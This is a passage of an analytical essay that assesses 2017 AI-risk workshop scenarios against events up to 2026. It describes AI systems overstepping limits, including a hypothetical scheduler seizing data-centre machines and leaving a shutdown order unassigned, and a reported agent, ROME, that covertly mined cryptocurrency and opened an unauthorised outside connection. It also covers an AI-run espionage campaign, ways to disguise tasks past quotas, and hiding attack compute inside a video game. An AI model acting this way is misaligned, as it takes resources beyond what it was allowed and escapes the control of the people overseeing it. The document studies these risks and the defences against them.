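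By late 2026 the forecast looked accurate about the pace of improvement. Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that the length of software task that leading AI models could complete had been doubling about every seven months in 2019 (about 3.3-fold growth a year) and about every four months in 2024 (eightfold growth a year). She added that the spring 2026 advances in finding software weaknesses had surprised the Bank of England.

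Attackers were using such systems too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's model, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people intervened at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. Some of the passwords that Claude reported obtaining didn't work.

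The campaign matches the contributors' fear that AI would automate the skilled parts of an attack, and the false claims resemble the errors they expected. But people still selected the targets, and Claude ran on Anthropic's computers, where the company could detect the activity and close the accounts. The scenario depends most on the assumption that the autonomous cyber warrior can work without a connection to computers like Anthropic's, and members of the blue team questioned that assumption in 2017.

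In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. There was no human attacker. The Arizona contributors had partly foreseen this. They wrote about software that attacks outside organisations by mistake, but they expected a government or a criminal to set it in motion, not an ordinary test.

Responsibility is harder to assign when there is no human attacker. Joseph A. Hall points out in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* (2026) that securities law often assumes an identifiable person who made a decision and formed an intent. If trading agents coordinated without any agreement between the firms using them, investigators might find no such person.

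Much of the capability in this scenario arrived within ten years, and real organisations have suffered break-ins. Those break-ins do not show software surviving for months in an isolated network without outside computing power, and no lasting cyberwar has forced essential services offline.

### The verdicts in late 2026

| Scenario | Date in the packet | Capability | Harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
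| Markets | None | In simulations | Not shown for adaptive AI | No |
| Information | Friend's email by 2030; combined tools by about 2032 | Largely arrived | Yes, including scams and blackmail; control of whole populations not shown | No |
| War | None | Partly arrived | None publicly known | No |
| Cyberattack | Before 2032 | Largely arrived; long survival in isolation not shown | Yes, break-ins in 2025 and 2026 | No |

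The last column is weaker evidence against the scenarios than it seems. The organisers' period runs from 2022 to 2042, and less than a quarter of it has passed. Suppose one of these catastrophes had a 20% chance of happening in those 20 years, with the same risk every year. The chance of getting through the first five years without it would be 0.8^(5/20), or about 95%. The lack of a catastrophe so far therefore gives someone who believed in the 20% risk in 2017 almost no reason to abandon that belief, and even less reason if the risk rises as the systems improve.

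The progress in the capability column is stronger evidence, but only about the scenarios' early steps. Persuading people in a paid experiment doesn't show that a government could control what its citizens believe, and a break-in at one company doesn't show that attacks would spread until nobody could stop them. The evidence for those later steps is not much better in 2026 than it was at the time of the Arizona meeting.

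## Two Arizona scenarios of lost control: a runaway scheduler and dependence on medical AI

In the last two scenarios in the Arizona packet, people lose control with no manipulator, propagandist, army or hacker involved. In one, a program that assigns work to computers takes over a company's data centres after an engineer makes a routine mistake when changing a setting. In the other, over about three decades, doctors and patients come to depend on an AI adviser that does improve people's health.

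### Two theses about goals and resources

The scheduler scenario relies on two theses that Arizona State University's Origins Project attributes to a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's goal can be entirely unrelated to how good it is at achieving goals. A very capable system could pursue something as trivial as shortening a queue, so making it more capable doesn't by itself give it aims that people share. The thesis implies only that capable systems could have bad goals, not that they usually will.

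The other thesis is about instrumental goals, which are useful for reaching other goals. Many different final goals share the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources, becoming more capable, and preserving oneself and one's goal. A chess program and a delivery planner have unrelated purposes, but both can calculate better with more computers. The contributors limited this claim to a "large class of goals" and to agents advanced enough to discover the sub-goals. A program told to finish one list of tasks on ten machines has much less reason to look for another machine.

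If both theses are true, a system with a harmless goal could still compete with people for resources. Some researchers therefore suggested limiting such a system's access to resources. The contributors, including Shahar Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Greg Cooper, wrote the scheduler scenario to show how such a limit might fail.

### How the scheduler takes over

A team at a large technology company has to improve how its data centres share out work. It uses a reinforcement-learning program that colleagues built. The program receives the current load on each machine, the queue of tasks and their priorities, and records of how long earlier tasks took. It assigns tasks to machines and scores higher when tasks finish sooner, with urgent tasks counting for more.

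The program also needs computers for its own calculations. During testing it runs on a single cluster of dedicated machines and does well, so the company starts using it for real work. When it runs short of memory a few months later, an engineer switches it from fixed capacity to load balancing, which spreads its calculations over whatever machines are free.

This is a sensible response to an ordinary problem, but the program's own calculations are now among the tasks it assigns. It can improve its score by giving itself machines, so it starts more and more copies of its own task at very high priority.

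In the final step, which the contributors marked as a "stretch", the engineers realise what is happening and order the program to stop. Their order is a task that needs a machine, and the program never assigns it one. To get their computers back, the engineers have to switch off every server by hand, including some in remote places.

### An illustration of the incentive

A small example with made-up numbers shows why the engineer's switch matters. Suppose a company has 100 machines and its users' jobs would take 900 machine-hours if perfectly arranged. The scheduler uses k machines to plan, which leaves 100 − k for the jobs. Better planning wastes less time, so the hours needed to finish everything are

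T = 900 / (100 − k) × (1 + 1/k).

Before the switch, k is fixed at 1 and the work takes 18.2 hours. The scheduler can choose how to arrange the jobs, but it can't change k, so it can't learn to take machines. After the switch, it can choose k.

| Machines the scheduler gives itself | Hours to finish the users' jobs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 11.4 |
| 9 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 11.8 |
| 50 | 18.4 |

The scheduler now has an incentive to take machines, but only up to nine, because taking more would slow down users' jobs. A goal that covers only those jobs therefore doesn't produce a runaway in this example, and the company would probably be pleased.

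A runaway needs a further mistake, such as a score that also counts the scheduler's own tasks. Suppose the score is the average time per task, weighted by priority. Ten user tasks of priority 1 take 60 minutes each, so the average is 60. The scheduler then adds 90 tasks of its own, each with priority 10 and lasting one minute, and the users' tasks slow down to 120 minutes. The new average is

(10 × 1 × 120 + 90 × 10 × 1) / (10 × 1 + 90 × 10) ≈ 2.3 minutes.

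The score has improved greatly while users wait twice as long, and adding more such tasks would improve it further. Russell and colleagues' robot vacuum cleaner exploits the same kind of mistake. The scenario depends on whether the program's own tasks count towards the score, which the contributors did not specify. They described the goal in one place as finishing users' tasks quickly and in another as "priority-weighted time-to-execute".

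This also offers a simple explanation for why the scheduler ignored the shutdown order. If its own tasks always have higher priority, the order stays at the back of the queue. This can happen even if the program doesn't understand the order and hasn't learned to preserve itself. Self-preservation would be hard to learn by trial and error if nobody had ever shut the program down.

### Would ordinary safeguards break the chain?

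A quota would stop the runaway if separate software enforced it and the scheduler couldn't change it. The contributors anticipated this objection and wrote that a system could get around such limits by gaining higher permissions, disguising its work as other tasks, manipulating users or taking physical control. Most of these methods require abilities that the scheduler in their story doesn't have, since it only produces a list of which task goes where. Disguise is the most plausible, because a quota that counts only tasks labelled as the scheduler's would miss any that it started under another label.

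Separate administration would prevent the last step. If the engineers can reach each machine through a channel that bypasses the queue, their order doesn't depend on the scheduler. They could also cut the power to a whole building, which is much faster than visiting each server. Even without a central switch, 100 technicians who needed five minutes per server could turn off 100,000 servers in about 83 hours, not counting travel. The outage could badly hurt customers who rent the machines, but people would still regain control, probably too easily for the scenario to count as loss of control under Bengio and colleagues' definition.

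The weak links don't make the accident implausible. The engineer who removed the fixed limit had a good reason, and a colleague might raise a quota for the same reason. The system's safety then depends on someone noticing that a routine change has given it a new incentive. Earlier tests couldn't have revealed the problem, because the incentive didn't exist when the team ran them.

The scheduler also doesn't go through an intelligence explosion, because it gets more computing power but doesn't redesign itself. In the first example, its gains shrink quickly: going from one machine to five saves 6.8 hours, but going from five to nine saves only 0.4 hours.

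### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

Researchers have since reported an AI agent that took computing resources without being asked. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ROME, an open-source agent trained on more than a million records of agents carrying out tasks. During training, the team, which is affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, discovered that ROME was trying to mine cryptocurrency (use computers to earn digital money) without being prompted to, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

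The researchers first noticed a problem when a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. They suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs and coincided with periods when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted some of the graphics processors meant for training. It had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, which could have weakened the team's supervision.

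As in the scheduler scenario, reinforcement learning produced an agent that used its operators' machines for something they hadn't requested, without an attacker. The same is true of the break-in at Hugging Face. However, ROME is weaker evidence for the thesis about instrumental goals than it first appears, because the thesis predicts that a system will gather resources to help it reach its goal, and the mining didn't help ROME with its assigned tasks. The agent may have learned that running all sorts of code sometimes earned a reward, without planning to acquire resources.

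The case also supports the argument for separate administration, because the firewall that detected the traffic was outside the agent's control. Axios reports that the researchers then tightened the agent's restrictions and improved its training. The account comes from the developers, and neither they nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' questions. The case shows that an agent can take computing power without being asked and cause some expense, but not that it can keep that power once people notice.

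### The medical adviser, stage by stage

The other scenario starts with overstretched doctors. Gireeja Ranade supplied the medical example, in which technology companies sell a device called AI-consult that listens in the consulting room. It sends the conversation to remote computers, which compare it with the patient's records and the doctor's past successes and failures, and return advice. Early versions show the advice on a screen. When later versions speak like a colleague, consultations become more efficient and patients are more satisfied and healthier.

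Insurers support AI-consult because they can pay fewer claims while keeping premiums high, and the US government supports it because it cuts costs and improves public health. As it spreads, some traditional hospitals and insurers lose business. They lobby for restrictions and ally with groups that oppose automation, arguing that AI-consult threatens jobs and human dignity. These campaigns mostly fail because the benefits are so clear, and some of the companies collapse.

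By 2030, the system reads body language and draws on genetic profiles, shopping habits, finances, legal histories and social media. At first, doctors keep their own personal data out of it. Then a series of court cases shows that monitoring doctors' physical and mental state could have prevented deaths, and new laws make access to all relevant data compulsory. Experts can no longer follow the system's reasoning. When patients die because of its decisions, courts rule that the benefits to humanity outweigh the risks to individuals. Some legal analysts suggest that slowing the system's development might be a crime.

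By 2040, AI-consult has begun to change patients' beliefs and behaviour by using the mental shortcuts and biases in their decision-making. Nobody knows whether its designers built in this ability or it emerged by itself. Some people raise ethical objections, but obesity, stress and infant deaths have fallen sharply, and nobody mounts a serious challenge.

By 2050, AI systems descended from AI-consult govern how people live in the United States and many other countries, and their advice is no longer under "transparent direct human control". Most people live longer, healthier and happier lives. A few communities opt out, and their health is usually much worse.

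The contributors thought similar dependence on AI could develop outside medicine. They imagined personal AI advocates that would first advise people, then write their arguments, and finally negotiate for them. Company lawyers and chief executives might also come to rely on such advocates, with no sure way to tell whose interests the advocates served.

### Why nobody has to attack and nothing has to break

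At each stage of the medical scenario, people have good reasons for what they do. Doctors want better diagnoses, insurers want fewer claims, and judges want fewer patients to die. The system also keeps improving health, as intended. People lose control because nobody decides on the combined result of these choices. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from many agents rather than from one decisive event.

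Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, developed a general version of this argument for the economy, culture and the state. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because the systems need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Some governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and are less accountable to them.

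If AI replaced most of this human work, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed. They would also find it harder to exert influence deliberately, because a strike achieves little if machines can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and states that kept people in charge would lose out to competitors, and that a loss of influence in one area would spread to others. For example, companies that profited from AI could use the money to lobby against limits on it. All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operators asked.

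They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer, but make fewer and fewer of the important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. The medical scenario ends in relative disempowerment, which rising health figures help to hide, much as rising GDP would in the economic version.

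The remedies can also make things worse. If the state supported people who had lost their jobs, they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. In the medical scenario, courts and legislators try to protect patients from bad doctors by forcing doctors to hand over their data, which removes one of the last limits on AI-consult.

### Would people really let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. He objects that in these scenarios feedback always makes the danger worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In his view, people respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done. They could organise, strike or change their government long before the technology reached the predicted stage, and serious conflict over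 AI might cause the biggest disruption.

The Arizona contributors included opposition in their scenario but made it easy to defeat. Companies with profits to lose lead it, and good health statistics are enough to beat them. A doctors' strike, a scandal over stolen genetic data or an election fought over AI-consult could change the course of events at several points. Countries might also make different choices, which would let people compare the results.

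This criticism makes the full chain less likely but doesn't show that it is impossible. AI-consult would be harder to oppose than most technologies because its benefits arrive early and its harms are hard to see. Kulveit and colleagues would add that governments and firms that held back might lose out to those that didn't. Opposition can succeed only if people notice what they are losing, so it is important to know how AI advice affects their judgement.

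### What reliance does to judgement

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked people six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose the questions and the language model so that the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people who could consult it declined only 6% of the time.

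Financial incentives made little difference to this gap. In one experiment, some participants won 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Those without AI declined to answer 21% of the time, and those with it 2% of the time. Among participants with no money at stake, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 on the study's scale. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unprompted, as it does when a device offers it in a consulting room, and had much the same effect.

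The experiments had to use wrong advice, because following a reliable adviser is usually sensible. This limits the comparison with AI-consult, which is right far more often than human doctors, so the experiments are more relevant to the rare cases in which it is wrong. A doctor who no longer stops to think "I don't know" is unlikely to catch those cases, and may feel more certain than before. The experiments also used film trivia at 10 cents a question, which is a poor substitute for medical decisions made by trained people.

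Evidence from ordinary use is less dramatic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for any that could disempower people by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgements or leading them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The potential for disempowerment was concentrated in personal areas such as relationships and health.

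The study mostly measured the possible effects of conversations on users rather than the actual ones. However, the researchers found some people who regretted sending messages written by Claude, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more positively than usual. Companies that train their assistants to please users may therefore encourage the problem, just as patient satisfaction helps AI-consult to spread. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic and the other two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study is not independent confirmation of that paper's argument.

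Sharma and colleagues also distinguish losing a skill from losing power over one's life. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go where they want. By this standard, a patient who lets AI-consult read a scan has lost nothing important. In the scenario, patients start to lose power over their lives around 2040, when the system begins to change what they believe and want.

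Critics of chatbots worry about lost skills too. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that a chatbot's single finished answer hides the intermediate steps through which people develop understanding, and that workers may have to use one to stay competitive even when they doubt it. But people can sometimes reverse the habit of relying on AI. The software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) described giving up their judgement over what the AI was doing, then taking it back in ways that included having the AI work in small steps they could test, editing its plans before it wrote any code, and asking it to explain the result. Standard multiple-choice survey questions had failed to detect the problem, which became visible only when students described it in their own words.

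### Is the medical outcome a catastrophe?

In this scenario, most people in 2050 are healthier and happier than people are today. This is a bad outcome only if people also value understanding and choosing how they live. Kulveit and colleagues think people should value this, because humanity would suffer an enormous loss if it could no longer direct its resources towards its own ends, even if nobody's quality of life fell. Someone who cares only about well-being can reasonably reject this view.

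Such a person should still worry that the good news comes from AI-consult, which controls the health data. The contributors added that there are fewer cases of mental and physical disability than anyone would expect. AI-consult might have prevented more illness, changed what counts as a disability in the records, or discouraged people from having disabled children without anyone having agreed to such a policy. Any of these would produce the same statistic, and outsiders have few ways to find out which is true.

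By 2050 the loss of control is close to irreversible, which is dangerous even though the harm is still uncertain. If there is a 5% chance in any decade that the system's aims shift in a way that hurts patients, the chance of at least one such shift in a century is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The harm would continue until people noticed the shift and corrected it, or indefinitely if they couldn't.

Turning off AI-consult would also be much harder than turning off the scheduler's servers. A government that became suspicious in 2050 would have to weigh an unexplained statistic against the easily measured danger of a shutdown, since people who live without AI-consult are much less healthy.

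## How far the meetings of 2017 got with countermeasures

The medical scenario in the Arizona packet ends with questions about how people could keep their skills and independence. It includes no countermeasures, which are technical, institutional or legal steps to prevent, detect or limit the harm. The other five topics came with at least a few suggestions, and groups that met in Oxford, in San Francisco and through the Hastings Center published longer lists.

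A long list of proposals can look like progress even when little work has gone into them, so it helps to grade each one by how much work it has received. A proposal is *named* when somebody has suggested it, and *specified* when it includes who would do what, and when, in enough detail for others to carry it out. It is *tested* once somebody has tried it against an attack or against data, and *adopted* once a company or government uses it, which sometimes happens without any testing. For example, "Shut the system down" is only named, while "The night operator cuts the power to the building within ten minutes of an alarm" is specified, and a drill would test it.

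### What the packet already proposed

The contributors wrote the packet before the workshop, so its countermeasures are their first ideas and not results of the discussion. The table shows what Arizona State University's Origins Project included under each topic.

| Topic | Countermeasures in the packet |
|---|---|
| Markets | Best practices, better-designed market rules, monitoring, regulation |
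| Information | Certified identity, ways to stop people making and spreading false content, fines, coordination among advertisers, parties and platforms |
| War | International norms, agreements, communication protocols, regulation |
| Cyberattack | Shutdown switches, expiry dates and other built-in limits; self-destruction of defensive software that faces defeat |
| Runaway scheduler | Fixed limits on computing resources, high-level monitoring and control |
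| Medical AI | None |

Every entry is named and none is specified. The packet mentions fines, for example, without saying who would pay them or for what.

The suggestions for cyber software come closest to a design, but the contributors conceded that limiting such software while keeping it useful is probably very hard. A shutdown switch works only if a message can reach the software, and in their main scenario the software sits inside an enemy network with almost no outside contact. An expiry date needs no message, because the software carries the date with it. But the software would have to read the time from the enemy's computers, and a short lifetime would make the weapon useless if it had to wait months to act.

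Copying makes the expiry date less reliable. If the software makes 50,000 copies of itself, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing its expiry date through a fault, the chance that at least one copy never expires and could go on multiplying is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

Certified identity has a more limited use. If a minister's office cryptographically signed every genuine video, viewers could check where a signed one came from. An unsigned video would look suspicious only if people had come to expect signatures. Signatures also wouldn't stop a political party from manipulating voters under its own name, which was half of what the contributors feared.

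### What the teams argued

New Equipment Digest reports arguments from two of the six sessions. On cyberattack, the blue team argued that the advanced AI needed for an attack would use so much computing power and communication that defenders could detect it. The red team thought attackers could easily hide this use behind innocent activity, for instance by getting people to play an addictive video game. John Launchbury answered "Not well" when asked how the defenders had fared.

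Launchbury was on the red team for that session. Kathleen Fisher had presented the scenario and also explained the red team's reply. The only recorded verdict therefore comes from the side opposing the defenders.

The game is a clever reply to part of the blue team's argument. Suppose an attack needs 10,000 hours of processing a day. That might attract attention in one rented data centre, but split among a million players it is only 36 seconds each, and an online game already exchanges data with a server all day. But the game only helps attackers who work over the open internet. Software inside an isolated military network can't reach the players' computers, so it can use only the ones it has broken into, where heavy use is easier to notice. For the packet's main story, the blue team's argument is better than Launchbury's answer suggests.

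To counter market manipulation, the blue team proposed treating manipulators like malware and recognising them from a database of known attacks. Michael Wellman, who had devised the scenario, thought this could be useful in finance. The method would probably catch fixed tricks such as spoofing, but not the adaptive manipulators in his scenario.

Experience with malware gives further reason for doubt. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), the report that followed the Oxford workshop, discusses VirusTotal, a Google service where anyone can upload a file and see which of more than 60 security tools recognise it as dangerous. An attacker can use the results to keep altering a program until most of the tools miss it. Researchers had already trained an AI agent to disguise malware in a similar way. A manipulator who could test trades against the market database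 would have the same advantage, so exchanges would have to keep the database secret, which would make it harder to share.

CSER wrote afterwards that the workshop had produced "numerous actionable take-home messages", and gave two examples. The first was to explore where AI safety and cybersecurity overlap, and the second was that there was room for new kinds of regulation in areas such as automated finance and health care. Both identify areas in which to look for countermeasures, but neither proposes a specific one. The second, for instance, does not say what the new regulation should require. It does suggest that the discussion added something on medical AI, on which the packet had contained only questions.

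### The promised materials and the end of the Origins Project

After the workshop, Krauss said that the Origins Project might design further workshops around one or two of the scenarios. His plan to publish material from the closed sessions was believable because the project had done this before. According to the ASU Origins Project's *Origins Project Newsletter* (2016), the project opened a free online archive for its private workshops in 2015. It had already posted material from a 2014 meeting on violence and videos from a 2015 meeting on extinctions, and it planned to add material from a 2016 workshop on brains and machines that Eric Horvitz had helped run.

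No such materials from the AI workshop have become public. The packet and the participant list are still the most detailed public documents about it.

The Origins Project lasted another 19 months. According to The State Press' *ASU's Origins Project to move under Interplanetary Initiative* (2018), Arizona State University concluded in July 2018 that Krauss had violated its sexual misconduct policy. In late September the university moved the project into its Interplanetary Initiative and dropped the name. Krauss wrote on Twitter that the project had "ended yesterday", and the project's Twitter page disappeared soon afterwards. The university's president, Michael Crow, described the project as Krauss's personal one.

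ASU News' *Origins Project will be transitioned into ASU's Interplanetary Initiative* (2018) says the initiative was concerned with the future of people in space and wanted the Origins staff for their skill at running events and talking to the public. The announcement doesn't mention AI. A workshop series that depends on one director can easily lose its unfinished work when the director leaves, and the unfinished work in Arizona included the countermeasures.

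### Oxford: a workshop followed by a year of writing

Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, who both served on teams at the Arizona meeting, chaired the Oxford workshop "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence" the same week, on 19 and 20 February 2017. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, the first day began with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics that focused on neglected risks. In the afternoon, participants discussed scenarios and then defences in groups. A smaller group met on the second day, agreed that somebody should write a research agenda, and voted on which measures seemed useful and feasible.

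The organisers and their co-authors drafted the report from the meeting notes and their own research, then sent the draft to all the attendees and to other specialists. The report was published in February 2018 with 26 authors, four of whom also appear on the team lists from the Arizona meeting.

The report has a narrower scope than the Arizona packet. It covers only deliberate harm using technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, whereas the Arizona organisers had asked for scenarios five to 25 years ahead. It leaves out wars that escalate because of ever-faster weapons, although it calls such threats "real, important, and urgent". The runaway scheduler and the medical adviser would also have been out of scope, since nobody in those stories intends harm.

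The scenarios are short stories about particular people. A woman who manages a security robot opens a brochure for model trains, which an AI system chose for her based on her online profile, and malware in the brochure steals her password. A cleaning robot joins a finance ministry's robots in an underground car park, sweeps corridors with them the next day, and explodes when it recognises the minister. A man who has ordered smoke bombs for a protest gets a visit from the police, whose prediction system is supposedly 99.9% accurate. If one person in 100,000 is planning an attack, such a system would flag about 100 innocent people for every guilty one.

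The most useful scenario for someone planning defences is about ransomware, which locks people's devices until they pay. In it, large companies use AI to find and repair flaws in their software. A year or two later, criminals use the same methods to find flaws in older phones and household gadgets, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each. Software makers stop the epidemic with an update that makes healthy computers seek out infected machines and forcibly remove the malware. The update also wrecks millions more devices and disrupts heating and lighting around the world. Few of the Arizona scenarios go on to describe the harm a defence does.

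Brundage and colleagues make four main recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on malicious uses of AI.
2. Researchers should take seriously that their work can serve both good and harmful ends, let this influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they foresee harm.
3. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of such problems, such as computer security.
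4. A wider range of people and specialists should take part in the discussion.

The report's recommendations are sensible but barely more specific than the Asilomar principles. For example, nobody could check in 2026 whether a researcher had taken the matter seriously enough. The report's list of research topics is more precise. It includes assessing the risk of some findings before publication, sharing dangerous results only among trusted organisations, building security features into AI chips, and central access, in which customers use an AI system over the internet while the provider keeps the model.

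The writers pose nearly all of these topics as questions, such as whether AI needs its own procedure for reporting flaws confidentially. They say they wanted to start a discussion about openness rather than propose a solution. The exception is red teaming, which they say AI developers should use extensively. They define it as security experts or an organisation's own members carrying out real attacks on its systems, with limits to prevent lasting damage.

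The report also describes what could go wrong with its proposals. A company might cite misuse as an excuse for keeping commercial secrets. Determined attackers with enough money can steal code that its owners won't publish. Central systems are easier to protect than millions of separate ones, but a break-in does more damage. Big companies and governments will probably protect themselves first, while small firms, poor states and private individuals will depend on whatever protection others build into widely used products. Spam filters show that this can work, but it gives a few companies even more data and power.

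### San Francisco: defences that already existed

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit interested in nanotechnology, cybersecurity and AI, held its workshop on 10 August 2017. Avin, Brundage and Richard Mallah had all been at the Arizona meeting too. Some researchers had begun to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner than before, and the organisers wanted to discuss what governments should do. AGI is roughly AI that equals or surpasses people at almost everything. Participants' estimates of the time until AGI ranged from 0 to 80 years. Duettmann (2017) therefore organises the meeting's white paper, *Artificial General Intelligence*, around three areas of high risk instead of dates: flaws in cybersecurity, near-term uses of AI, and rivalry among those building AGI.

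Cybersecurity has the most developed proposals. One would have the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, disclose the flaws it collects in other people's software. The NSA would privately tell each affected company and its customers about the flaws, then publish any that remained after a deadline. Suppose a repair costs a company $2 million. While few people know of the flaw, the company sees a 5% chance of an attack costing it $10 million, an expected loss of $0.5 million, so it does nothing. Publication would raise the chance to 60% and the expected loss to $6 million, so the company pays for the repair before the deadline.

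This proposal is almost fully specified. It sets out who would act and in what order, but not how long the deadline would be. The NSA would have a strong reason to refuse, because it would lose flaws that it could use for spying. Customers would also suffer if a company went bankrupt or couldn't repair the flaw in time.

Other defences had been tested long before the meeting. Engineers have known since the 1960s and 1970s how to give each program only the permissions it needs, and the verified operating-system core seL4 had withstood a red-team attack. These defences are hard to adopt because companies have built a multi-trillion-dollar economy on weaker software and would have to replace much of it. More workshops on inventing defences would do little to speed their adoption.

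Some participants saw an advantage in weak defences against hacking, because a developer ahead in the race to AGI could hack a rival to slow it down instead of going to war, and use the extra time to work on safety. Others thought such attacks could make the situation less stable, and the meeting didn't settle the matter.

The proposals on rivalry are bolder and less developed. Governments might classify AI systems as green, yellow or red and forbid the red ones, such as systems that rewrite themselves, but Duettmann points out that software is hard to monitor. Countries might also sign a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, which would release a country's national secrets if that country broke the rules. This would discourage cheating, but the white paper compares the risk of a flaw to the dangers of a Cold War doomsday device. If the contract had a 1% chance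 each year of releasing secrets by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken release in 20 years would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and few governments would accept that risk.

Participants also disagreed on questions that any treaty would have to settle. Some thought the world would be safer with several AGI developers checking one another, while others preferred a single developer with enough of a lead to slow down. Some wanted to delay AGI, perhaps for ever, and others wanted to reach it quickly, before more competitors joined the race. The general advice to governments was correspondingly mild: investigate near-term threats, encourage cooperation, and give more money to AI safety organisations, where many of the participants worked.

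### The Hastings Center: a congress with a deadline

The Hastings Center project began after Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, attended the Puerto Rico conference and was struck by how few people there worked on machine ethics or on how engineers manage accidents in complicated systems. He proposed bringing these fields together, with Stuart Russell, Bart Selman and the Arizona law professor Gary Marchant as co-chairs. According to Wallach and colleagues, the project held three two-day workshops for 20 to 25 people each, starting in the autumn of 2015. Marchant and Selman also took part in the Arizona workshop.

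The draft final report is undated, but it describes a September 2018 planning meeting as having already taken place. The Carnegie Council (2018) hosted Wallach, Russell and Selman at a public event on the project that December.

The first of the three main recommendations is the most detailed proposal for an institution from any of these meetings. Companies, governments, international bodies and research laboratories would convene an International Congress for the Governance of AI by November 2019. The congress would begin setting up a body to monitor AI development and look for gaps in oversight. To fill a gap, the body would first consider technical fixes, good practice in companies, and "soft law", such as standards and insurance conditions, which no legislature has to pass. Binding laws would follow only where these weren't enough. The planning meeting took place in New York during the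 United Nations General Assembly.

Speed is a good reason to prefer soft law because, as Wallach and colleagues argue, laws are slow to pass and hard to change. But soft law works best on companies that already want to behave well. The report says some laws are still necessary to deter dangerous practices and punish serious breaches of standards, but the summary of the plan doesn't say who would decide that softer measures had failed.

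The other two recommendations are to train scholars who combine AI with social science and ethics, and to study how AI affects one sector of the economy at a time, starting with health care. That study would cover the trade-offs in obtaining AI's benefits and could have examined most of the steps in Arizona's AI-consult scenario. The workshops mostly set aside autonomous weapons, unemployment and strictly legal questions because other groups were giving them more attention.

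### Central access and red teaming by 2026

In February 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported one, an espionage campaign. Central access gave Anthropic a way to stop the attackers, but it did not prevent the first break-ins.

Not all developers chose central access. The team behind ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training, released an open-source agent. People who run a model on their own machine have no account that a developer could close. Brundage and colleagues had asked how central access could survive as computing power became cheaper and more people could run such systems themselves.

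By 2026, companies had also adopted a practice similar to red teaming, such as the hacking test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the 2018 report, red teaming means people attacking an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses. The test was closer to another topic in the report, predicting how advances in AI will help attackers. But the report's condition that such exercises should have limits to prevent lasting damage applies to both, and those limits failed when the attack reached another company.

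### Influence or coincidence?

If a proposal appears in a 2018 report and in a company's practice in 2025, the company may have taken it from the report. The company may also have adopted it for its own reasons, or the same people may have brought the idea to both.

Central access fits the second explanation well. The 2018 report describes it as a commercial arrangement that was already emerging, and a company that sells access to a model has an obvious reason not to give the model away. Suppose there was a 90% chance that such a company would keep its model on its own computers if it had never seen the report, and a 95% chance if it had followed the report. Seeing the company do so multiplies the odds that it followed the report by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is hardly evidence. Red teaming was an even older practice, which the report took from computer security. The officials and scholars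 who met in Oxford in 2008 had already recommended it for catastrophic risks in general.

The third explanation deserves some weight, because Amodei and two other authors worked at OpenAI in 2018, and Amodei later led Anthropic. He may have carried the report's ideas into the company, or he may have helped write down opinions he would have acted on anyway. Anthropic's behaviour would look the same either way.

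Much of the likeness between the Oxford report and the Arizona packet also comes from common authorship, as Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed to both. Both describe malware that has to act without instructions, mention DARPA's 2016 hacking contest, and cite several of the same works, including an experiment with automated phishing on Twitter and a system for altering faces in video. The Arizona organisers sent out the packet on the second day of the Oxford workshop, too early for either meeting's conclusions to have shaped it much.

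The Bank of England's work on trading agents looks like a coincidence. CSER had written in its note that there was room for new regulation of automated finance, but the Bank was mainly worried about herding, not manipulation. Financial regulators also had their own reasons to study automated trading after the Flash Crash.

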